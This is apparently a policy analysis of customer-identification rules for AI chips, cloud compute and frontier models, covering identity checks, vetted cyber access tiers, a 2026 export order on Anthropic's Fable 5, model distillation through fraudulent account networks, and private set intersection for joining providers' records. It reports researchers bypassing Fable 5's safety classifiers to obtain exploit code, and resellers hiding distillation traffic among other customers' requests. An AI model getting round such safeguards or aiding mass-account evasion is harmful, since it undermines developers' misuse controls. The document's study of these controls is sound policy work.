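Host governments can collect information that American officials can't easily get. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If a site had imported 10,000 chips but drew only enough power for 4,000, inspectors would have reason to look for the rest. They could also compare Malaysia's figures with the exporters' records. The disclosures described so far wouldn't identify the companies that rent the chips.

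Chip makers can place their own conditions on buyers and offer tools for monitoring chips after the sale. Nvidia has developed monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, which operators can choose to install. It could help an honest operator account for its chips, but an operator that wanted to hide something could simply not install it. Nvidia would still need the operator's customer records to find the end user, and the reseller's records too if a reseller had rented the machines.

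## Controlling who may use a model

A company that can't rent enough accelerators to train a powerful model may still be able to use one over the internet. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have asked some users for identity documents, and both now reserve their models' strongest cybersecurity and biology functions for vetted users. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

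### Why a model is harder to track than a chip

Officials can track a chip by its serial number and visit the building where it is supposed to be, but the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, points out that neither is possible with a model that customers use over the internet. The user registers with an email address and a form that doesn't ask for nationality. The developer also sees an internet address, but a virtual private network (VPN) can hide the user's location by routing traffic through another country. An American user can also forward the model's answers to someone abroad.

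A threshold like those proposed for computing power would help little. A cloud provider looking for large training runs can ignore its small customers, but someone looking for a way into one piece of software may need only a few requests to a model. A developer therefore can't assume that a small account is harmless. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

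The developer's advantage is that it can read the requests. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine each exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this "safety margin" catches more harmful ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that staff could investigate misuse.

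But a request doesn't always reveal what the user intends. A security engineer testing her employer's software and a criminal planning to break into it may type the same words. A classifier given only those words has to block both or answer both. The developer can treat them differently only by knowing something about who is asking.

### An identity check, step by step

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check that organisations had to pass to use some advanced models through its API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Anthropic began asking some consumers for identity documents in April 2026 and formalised the practice in a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*.

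Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that works roughly as follows:

1. A prompt appears when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or during what the company calls routine integrity, safety and compliance checks.
2. The user photographs an original passport, driving licence or national identity card. Photocopies, screenshots, student cards and digital licences don't count.
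3. The user may also have to take a live selfie, for comparison with the photo on the document.
4. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects the images and runs the check.
5. Persona stores the images. Anthropic sets the rules for how long it keeps them and can look at them through Persona's system, but doesn't make its own copies.
6. A user who fails can try again, then ask Anthropic for help through a form. Anyone whose account Anthropic bans can appeal on a separate form.

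OpenAI runs separate checks on people and businesses. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says a business should have its legal name, address and registration or tax number ready, and that OpenAI may compare these with official records. A person can verify only one account or organisation. Someone who fails has less recourse than at Anthropic, because OpenAI's staff can't override the result or explain it further. Some versions of the check do allow retries or appeals. A user who fails keeps any access they already had.

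Age checks require less information. Anthropic uses a different company, Yoti, to confirm that a user is an adult. Yoti deletes the images as soon as it has checked them and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. Checks against abuse are harder to run this way because a developer needs a record to review an appeal or notice the same document used on several accounts.

A successful identity check shows that the person holding the phone has a genuine document, but not who that person works for. In the earlier example, a new company's main investor secretly acts for a Chinese firm on the Entity List. The company's American founder would match his own passport, and its Delaware papers are real. OpenAI's list of what businesses should prepare doesn't include their owners' names. OpenAI's risk screening might find the investor, but a bank would at least have asked about anyone who owned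 25% or more.

### Stronger functions for vetted users

Developers can offer the same model with different safeguards. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it offers that model only to vetted security teams and life scientists.

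Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
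| Default limit on users | None | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

For the upper tiers, Anthropic wants evidence of the applicant's work as well as its identity. A security-testing firm can use an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent contract, report or client reference with the confidential parts removed. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A three-month-old company that could pass an ordinary identity check would struggle to produce this evidence.

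Approved accounts could be stolen or shared, so the programme also has rules that apply after approval. Organisations in the upper tiers must attest that they run background checks, use sign-in methods that resist phishing and replace their API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. If an organisation using Anthropic's own developer platform exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic relies on customers' attestations for some of these safeguards, but it can enforce the user limit itself.

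OpenAI launched its equivalent, Daybreak, in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individual adults can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red. Individuals also need hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a sign-in, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide.

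Stronger models require more approval. Blue approval is enough for GPT-6 Sol to refuse fewer security requests. GPT-6 Astra relaxes its safeguards only for users in organisations with Red approval, and GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further, separate approval. According to OpenAI, approved users still work under the standard safeguards until an administrator enables the approval and, in the company's coding app, the user also switches it on for a request.

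Access to models for biology works in a similar way. OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. An amateur biologist or a scientist between jobs could find that hard.

The tiers let both companies keep strict filters for the public without stopping most professional security work. They also favour established organisations, since an independent researcher, however skilled, can't apply for the upper cyber tiers at either company. Neither company's description of its cyber programme gives figures for how many applicants it refuses or how often approved users misuse their access, so it is hard to judge whether the requirements are too strict or too loose.

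### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 became public, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the definition of a foreign person excluded lawful residents of the United States but included companies not incorporated there. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Even checking every user's passport wouldn't have shown who counted as a foreign person, because a foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder lawfully lives in the United States.

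The government was reacting to a report by researchers at Amazon, which also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could also find them. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

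The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second power concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country, including close allies.

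It was also doubtful whether answering a user's question is an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not its code or weights. Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce might reply that a foreign developer could build a copy of the model from enough of its answers. It finds this unconvincing, because engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the program as this kind of export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear.

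Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the legally required process for controlling an emerging technology. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

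The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for that model. Around the same time, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

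Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupts more ordinary programming work. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards for testing. Although the order was about nationality, Anthropic didn't announce a nationality check, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what, if anything, the company had changed to keep foreigners out.

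The outcome suggests that the bypass worried officials more than the nationality of the people who might use it. Export law let them act within days, but it restricts products based on who receives them and where. A power to suspend a model until its developer fixed a specific fault would have suited the problem better. Anthropic said it supported such a power if Congress set out a fair and transparent process for using it.

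### When another company sells the model

Anthropic vets customers for its cyber tiers even when they buy a model through Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A customer opens an Anthropic account, proves that it controls its cloud account by running a command there, and applies through Anthropic's website. Once Anthropic approves, the customer turns on the tier for the linked account.

The cloud company's systems still affect what the developer can monitor. On one of Google's services, customers must agree to share data with Anthropic before they can use their tier. The programme normally requires people to review automated safety warnings, but Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet allow this. For now, only organisations that Anthropic has exempted from its data-retention rules can use the programme on Bedrock. OpenAI also sells versions of its Daybreak models through Bedrock.

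These arrangements cover only the vetted users. The developer still has to rely on the cloud company to identify ordinary marketplace customers.

When a company builds another developer's model into its product, that company stands between the developer and the final customer. Anthropic's rules for such cases depend on how much control the final customer has over the model. A security firm may apply to use the stronger functions itself and give its clients finished work that its staff have reviewed. It may also apply to sell a defensive tool whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Each service or product needs its own approval. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own requests to the model. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users from reselling or embedding their access, and has a separate partner programme for companies that serve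 outside customers.

Under these rules, the developers mostly do not have to identify their customers' customers. That is simpler than the approach BIS took in November 2026, when it told chip sellers to learn what checks data centres run on their renters. The developers' approach works only because few products need the restricted functions. Either company would lose much of its revenue if it forbade businesses to build products on its ordinary models.

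The June order showed how widely a restriction on an ordinary model can affect businesses. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses to look for Fable 5 in their internal tools, automated agents and customer services. Some systems switch to the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using it without deciding to. If Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans, each of these businesses might have had to work out which of its employees and contractors were foreign.

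### False accounts and copied models

A user can also misuse a model by asking it a very large number of harmless questions and training a weaker model to imitate its answers. This is called distillation. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had gained access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. The same month, OpenAI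 told Congress that people linked to DeepSeek had reached OpenAI's models through third parties that hid where the requests came from.

These claims come from the developers themselves, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind them. Anthropic also used the episode to argue for stricter export controls on chips, which it had long supported. The figures still show why checking each account separately is inadequate. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 each, which one busy customer could reach in a few weeks. The developer can detect the copying only by linking the accounts, for instance through a shared payment method or similar requests sent at the same times.

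Identity checks should make this more expensive. If every account needed a different passport and a matching face, a reseller would have to find thousands of willing people. But the organisers who bought up cold medicine recruited such people, and a verified account might be worth much more than a box of tablets. Neither company checks every user, so a reseller can also use only the functions that don't trigger a check. A reseller with a real business could pass OpenAI's business check and then secretly serve customers in countries where OpenAI doesn't sell.

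### Models that anyone can download

These checks don't apply to a model whose weights the developer has published. Users can retrain such a model to remove its refusals, and nobody can withdraw it as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Critics can therefore argue that access checks burden honest users while others download a model that is nearly as good.

The Fable 5 episode partly supports them. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a company known for publishing its models' weights. Kimi found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could also produce the demonstration. Keeping foreigners from using Fable 5 would have achieved very little for flaws this simple.

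Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and a few simple flaws are weak evidence about harder work. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If so, an attacker with a downloaded model would still be at a disadvantage on difficult targets.

It is uncertain how long the disadvantage lasts. In October 2025, Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests to estimate that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The estimate is more than a year old and predates the Mythos models. An average across general tests could also hide a longer lag in a specialised skill such as writing exploits.

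Even a short lag has some value, because defenders can use the restricted model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equivalent. But they need access quickly. If the lag is three months, a two-week review for Red Team Access uses up about a seventh of it, and Anthropic says its reviews are taking longer than that. The June order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for, and the first to regain access waited two weeks.

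Copying may also shorten the lag. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, is one of the three companies that Anthropic accused of it. If answers from closed models help open ones catch up, a developer that fails to stop mass false accounts also weakens its own access tiers. It isn't known how much of the open models' progress came from distillation and how much from their developers' own research.

Many people who download the largest open models would still have to rent hardware from a cloud provider, because these models need several accelerators to run at a useful speed. The provider could identify these customers, but it would know much less about them than a developer knows about its own users.

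## Joining records held by different providers

As Ansari notes, each cloud provider's billing records cover only its own customers, and a customer that one provider refuses can spread its work over several others. A prescription database adds up what one patient received from pharmacies that can't see each other's records, but nobody does the same for rented accelerators. Adding up the records would be fairly easy. Deciding who may see them is harder, because they reveal companies' plans and the law restricts whom a provider may tell.

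### One buyer and three providers

Suppose a Shanghai company rents 400 H100s for a year from each of three cloud providers, in Malaysia, Japan and Germany. The providers have different owners, and their data centres aren't connected. If the chips use 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, the records look like this:

| | Each provider's record | Joined record |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 400 | 1,200 |
| Aggregate TPP | 6.3 million | 19.0 million |
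| Operations in a year | 5.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The joined record exceeds both BIS's limit of 12 million TPP and the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, although no single provider's record reaches either.

Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model on all 1,200 chips, but training across distant sites is getting easier. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds.

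No current rule would reliably catch this buyer. The November 2026 rule counts the capacity at one data centre or at linked ones. BIS might argue that the buyer linked the three sites by using software to make them work on one model, but the operators wouldn't know about each other. According to National Law Review, BIS can also impose a licence requirement by warning a company that particular chips pose an unacceptable risk, but it would first have to discover the three contracts.

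Lawyers are also unsure how an operator should add up rentals across its own sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule leaves unclear whether separate Chinese customers count together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each customer group across linked sites. Either way, an operator counts only the rentals it provides itself.

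The EU's AI Act comes closer to providing a combined total, because a developer has to count all the computing used for training, wherever it rented the machines. But the Act covers only models offered in the EU, and it relies on the developer to report the total. A company that split its order among providers to avoid attention is unlikely to report it.

### Three designs

Any scheme first has to recognise the same buyer in different providers' records. This should be easier than matching patients' records, because companies have registration numbers. If the Shanghai company signed each contract through a different subsidiary, the providers would also need to record the parent company. If it used front companies with convincing false papers, joining the records wouldn't expose it.

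Under a government registry, every provider would regularly report its larger customers, for example everyone renting more than 250 H100s. Software would add up each customer's chips across providers and flag the Shanghai company when its total passed the limit. Officials would also learn about every other large customer, most of which would be doing nothing wrong.

Providers could instead exchange information directly, as US banks do under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The section protects banks from lawsuits when they share information about possible money laundering or terrorist financing. A bank that chooses to take part registers with FinCEN, checks that the other bank has registered too, and may use what it learns only for limited purposes, such as deciding whether to keep an account.

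Under a similar law for cloud providers, the German provider could ask the other two about the Shanghai company. But it would need a reason to ask, and an order for 400 chips from a customer who pays on time might not be one. Direct exchange is therefore better for following up a suspicion than for finding a buyer who looks ordinary to each provider.

Cryptographic matching lets providers compare their whole customer lists without showing them to each other, so nobody has to be suspicious beforehand.

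| Design | What other providers learn | What the government learns | What a breach exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government registry | Nothing, unless officials tell them | Every reported customer and its capacity | The whole file |
| Direct exchange | Details of the customers they ask or hear about | Only what a provider reports | The exchanges that the breached provider kept |
| Cryptographic matching | Which customers they share | Only what a provider reports | The breached provider's own list and its matches |

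### How private set intersection works

Egan and Heim suggest a matching technique called private set intersection, which shows two parties the entries their lists have in common and hides the rest. Scrambling customers' names with a public formula wouldn't give the same protection, because a provider could scramble the name of every company in a public register and see which results appeared on its rival's list. Private set intersection prevents this by having each provider add a secret number.

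Suppose Provider A serves Alder, Birch and Cedar, and Provider B serves Cedar, Dogwood and Elm. The providers agree on a public code for each company and on a calculation: raise the code to a secret power, divide by 101 and keep the remainder. Provider A's secret power is 3 and Provider B's is 7.

1. Provider A applies its secret power to its customers' codes and sends the results to Provider B.
2. Provider B applies its own secret power to those results and returns them in the same order.
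3. Provider B applies its secret power to its own customers' codes and sends these results to Provider A in random order.
4. Provider A applies its secret power to them.
5. Provider A compares the two lists, which have now both been through both calculations.

| Provider | Customer | Public code | After its own provider's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alder | 5 | 24 | 16 |
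| A | Birch | 12 | 11 | 29 |
| A | Cedar | 20 | 21 | **82** |
| B | Cedar | 20 | 33 | **82** |
| B | Dogwood | 30 | 47 | 96 |
| B | Elm | 40 | 83 | 26 |

Only 82 appears on both lists. It is the third result Provider B returned, so Provider A knows the shared customer is Cedar. The method works because raising a number to the power of 3 and then 7 gives the same result as raising it to the power of 7 and then 3. Anyone could work out the secrets from numbers this small, but real systems use numbers so large that this is impractical.

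A match alone means little, because many honest companies rent from several clouds. The providers also need to know whether a shared customer's combined capacity passes the limit. In 2019, Google released Private Join and Compute, software that can add up figures attached to matching entries without revealing the individual figures. It gives one total for all the matches, so a scheme for computing power would have to adapt it to produce a total for each customer.

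Comparing providers two at a time can also miss a customer that reaches the limit only across three or more providers. Any two of the Shanghai company's providers would find that it rents 800 H100s from them combined, or 12.7 million TPP, which is above the limit. If the company instead rented 300 chips from each of four providers, no pair would reach the limit. Detecting this would require a calculation that includes every provider at once, which is possible but more complicated.

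A provider could also abuse the system by adding names to its list to find out whether a rival has customers by those names. An auditor could check that each entry corresponds to a real contract. The method finds only exact matches, so it overlooks a customer whose name is spelled differently on two lists, and nobody can look through the scrambled lists for near matches as state employees do with patients' records.

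### What companies already share

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information about customers who try to copy their models, according to a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment. It isn't clear whether the companies share customers' names or only descriptions of the methods.

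Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the three companies aren't sure how much information competition law lets them share. President Trump's AI Action Plan proposed an information-sharing centre that would deal partly with copying by distillation.

In September 2026, three US security agencies said that six firms based in China had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Four competing developers own these models, so each probably saw only part of the activity.

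Cloud companies have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks for much longer, through bodies such as the Information Technology Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Members typically share technical details, such as samples of malicious software or the internet addresses that attackers use. A member can block an address without knowing who is behind it. To detect a split order, providers would have to share customers' identities and order sizes, which are much more sensitive.

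Several researchers have proposed registries that would use unique identifiers to track chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Ansari thinks this is feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. A registry would show, for example, that an operator in Malaysia owned 5,000 H100s, but not who rented them. It would be more useful alongside customer records. If the operator's reported customers and its own work accounted for only 3,800 chips, inspectors could ask about the other 1,200.

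### What the law allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main obstacle to a voluntary registry in the United States. It forbids companies that offer computing services to the public from volunteering customer records to a government agency, with exceptions such as when the customer consents or someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Investigators can use a subpoena to demand a customer's name, address, payment details and type of service. For more detailed records of use, they generally need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation.

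These restrictions don't apply when a provider gives such records to another company. The Act therefore lets a provider tell its competitor about the Shanghai company's 400 chips, but usually not the Commerce Department. Congress would probably have to authorise a registry explicitly. Heim and colleagues point out that providers already have to report child sexual abuse material, and Congress included an exception in the Act for those reports.

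European data protection law covers information about people, so it applies to the names and birth dates of a company's directors and owners but not to the number of chips the company rents. The German provider would need a legal ground to share those personal details and could share no more than necessary. A European law that required reporting would provide one. For a voluntary exchange, the provider would have to show that its legitimate interests outweighed the rights of the people concerned. The law may still apply even if the names are scrambled.

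An American registry would also have difficulty obtaining personal data from Europe, because European law generally doesn't recognise a foreign agency's demand for such data unless an international agreement supports it. In 2022 the EU's highest court also struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners, because the rule interfered too much with the owners' privacy.

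Competition law matters most when providers exchange records directly. If rival providers know which customers each serves and how much those customers buy, they can more easily divide up the market or avoid undercutting each other. The risk is greater because three companies hold most of the market. Providers might also be acting as a cartel if they agreed to refuse a customer.

Egan and Heim were somewhat encouraged by an earlier statement from the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The statement offers weaker support for sharing the size of customers' orders, because that is commercial information. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the Commerce Department to work with both agencies on specific guidance.

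The same figures can be trade secrets. If a start-up tripled its rented capacity, a competitor could infer that it was about to train a new model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both rent out computing power and develop AI, so a provider that received the figures might be one of the start-up's competitors.

### Who may read the file, and for how long

These risks are a reason to keep the records away from other providers and show officials only part of them. Software could add up each customer's reports and reveal the customer's identity to a small team only if the total passed the limit. Passing the limit would justify asking the customer for an explanation, but it wouldn't show that the customer had done anything wrong.

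American states differ on whether police need a judge's approval to search prescription records, and a cloud registry would raise the same question. Its records would be less intimate than a list of someone's medicines, but an officer who could search them freely could track a company's research for years without any evidence of a crime. Requiring a court order based on specific facts would match what the Stored Communications Act already requires for detailed records.

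How long the registry needs to keep records depends on what it measures. BIS limits capacity, so a registry that enforced the limit would need only records of current rentals and could delete most of them soon after a contract ended. A threshold for total operations would require records covering a whole training project. Investigators would want records kept for years after the customer left, as India's order and the 2024 proposal both provide.

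The software would flag some customers by mistake. It could merge two companies with similar names, or treat a reseller with a hundred small clients as one large user. It could also count the same chips twice. If CoreWeave rented 1,000 H100s to Microsoft and Microsoft rented them to a start-up, both providers might report a customer with 1,000 chips. A registry would need to record which contracts covered the same machines.

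US credit-reporting law offers a model for correcting such mistakes. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report has to say so and name the agency that supplied it. If the applicant disputes an entry, the agency usually has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it can't verify. The law protects individual consumers, so a cloud registry would need its own version for companies.

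Investigators might object that notifying customers would warn the guilty ones, which is why banks are not allowed to reveal their suspicious activity reports. A judge could let investigators delay the notice for a fixed period. Permanent secrecy would be hard to justify, because a company that lost access to accelerators over a clerical error might never find out why.

### For and against a central file

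The strongest reason for a central file is that whoever holds it can find a buyer whom no provider suspects. They can also trace subsidiaries to a common parent and compare records that don't match exactly, which is difficult with private set intersection. The file could be fairly small if it includes only large customers.

Critics can reply that even a small file would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it would show which companies were building powerful models and where. Governments have failed to protect more sensitive records. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check information on 21.5 million people. A government could also gradually extend the file to smaller customers or use it for unrelated investigations.

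A central file also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The DEA had every distributor's opioid shipments in one database, and pharmacies still received billions of tablets. The shared log for cold medicine could block a sale on the spot by comparing each purchase with a simple legal limit. No equivalent limit applies to most cloud customers, so officials would have to investigate each large total.

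An independent clearinghouse, like the one in the opioid distributors' settlement, could reduce some of these risks. It could add up providers' reports without showing them to competitors, and give the government only the totals above the limit. It would still be a target for thieves, and in the United States it would need a law allowing it to share those totals.

A registry or clearinghouse would cover only the providers that report to it. If German and Japanese providers took part and the Malaysian one didn't, the records would include 800 of the Shanghai company's 1,200 chips. That would still exceed BIS's limit, but the company could bring the recorded total within the limit by moving another 100 chips to Malaysia. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed an international body to share information about risks and align countries' standards, modelled on the one that sets rules against money laundering.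 Governments also exchange financial intelligence through the Egmont Group, which had 166 member agencies at the time.

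## How cloud customers and AI users have responded

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers drew 522 public comments, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Technology companies and trade associations criticised it heavily, while privacy groups objected mainly to the data it would collect. The rule apparently never took effect, so these comments show only what organisations expected to happen. There is much less evidence of how customers actually behave, and some of the best comes from identity checks on other online services.

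### Support for the 2024 proposal

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, argued that restricting chip sales to China would achieve little if Chinese developers could use the same chips in American clouds. According to Asia Financial, she said providers should have to know "who their biggest customers are training the biggest models". Her argument supports only part of the proposal, which covered every foreign customer, including people on free trials. It better supports a scheme like Egan and Heim's, which would check only the largest customers.

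Film studios wanted broader checks. In 2022, at an earlier stage of the rule, the Motion Picture Association argued that the rule's definitions covered web hosting and domain name registration. That reading would have helped studios find the people behind pirate sites, but it alarmed the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized web hosts, cloud providers and similar companies. The coalition asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal.

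### How much a check would cost

Commerce estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes to verify a customer and record the result, at a cost of about $39. The coalition replied that banks spend between $500 and $4,500 on a KYC review, and take 31 to 210 days to complete one. Commerce expected each provider to have between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year that needed checking. For a provider with 1,000, the estimates come to:

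| Estimate | Cost per check | Cost of 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | $39 | $39,000 |
| Banks, lowest | $500 | $500,000 |
| Banks, highest | $4,500 | $4.5 million |

The banks' figures are a poor guide to the cost of checking an ordinary cloud customer. They come from a survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. Banks may also have to investigate where a large client's money comes from. A check on one person can be much quicker: Anthropic's typically takes the user less than five minutes, according to the Free Press Journal, although that excludes the time staff spend on failed checks and appeals. Twenty minutes therefore seems plausible for an individual but optimistic for a company with owners in several countries.

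The coalition's argument about setup costs was stronger. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. Spread over 1,000 new accounts, that would add $1,000 to each check in the first year, while a large cloud provider could spread the same work over far more customers.

Commerce considered exempting small firms but decided against it, because attackers could use those firms to reach everyone else. This concern is reasonable, since hackers who change servers frequently would soon find the providers that didn't check. But Commerce didn't know how many small firms the rule would affect. In the Federal Register (2024), it estimated that the total annual cost would be between $270,672 and $171.7 million. It also said it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits.

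### Checking everyone to find the foreigners

The proposal applied to services on which customers can run software that "is not predefined", a phrase it didn't explain. The coalition argued that this could include blogging sites and online folders for family photos. Commerce had also named "proxy services" as an example, which might mean VPNs, even though a VPN customer can't install software on the provider's machines. The coalition had an interest in making the rule sound absurd, and Commerce probably didn't intend to regulate family photo folders. Still, a company facing large fines would have had good reason to read an unclear definition cautiously.

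A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that a provider had to verify only its foreign customers but couldn't know who was foreign without checking everyone. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a privacy group that supported the proposal's aim, pointed out that an American driving licence doesn't prove citizenship or permanent residence, because foreign visitors can get one. Americans might therefore have had to show a passport to rent a server. The proposal also counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, so a provider could perhaps have relied on other evidence, but Commerce didn't say what would be enough.

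The group expected providers to keep copies of these documents to protect themselves in an audit, which would make the providers a target for thieves. It asked Commerce to require providers to destroy the documents promptly after verifying a customer. It also thought two years was too long to keep every foreign customer's details, since very few would ever misuse the service. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) and Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) raised similar concerns about privacy and free speech.

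The Computer & Communications Industry Association (2024), which represents large technology companies, added that other governments might copy the rule and use it to find dissidents and journalists. It also warned that providers might stop offering free security services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. Even a cheap identity check could make these services too expensive to give away, because their users bring in no revenue.

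### Whether the checks would work

Critics often cited a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives who advise the president. The committee concluded that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce abuse, because attackers would buy stolen identities or take over existing accounts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged the Commerce Department to consider these findings.

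The prediction is plausible, given how easily buyers of cold medicine used false IDs. But the companies on the committee had an interest in avoiding the rule, and the committee acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous studies of the alternatives, so both sides had very little data. The criticism applies more to hackers, who need one cheap server for a few days, than to an AI developer who needs thousands of chips for months. The developer would have to maintain a convincing false identity while paying many millions of dollars.

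### Whether customers would leave

Amazon's cloud division warned that the rule could drive customers to foreign providers or to their own, less secure machines (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Jeff Watkins of the consultancy XDesign made the same prediction in ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*. He also thought that Chinese customers might set up American companies to rent on their behalf. The trade group NetChoice worried that reports on foreign customers' training runs could discourage international research.

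India's 2022 order to record customers' identities provides some evidence of how companies respond to such rules. The order also applied to VPN companies, and several of them, including ExpressVPN and Surfshark, removed their servers from India and supplied Indian internet addresses from servers abroad. Customers could still buy the service, but the Indian authorities had less control over it.

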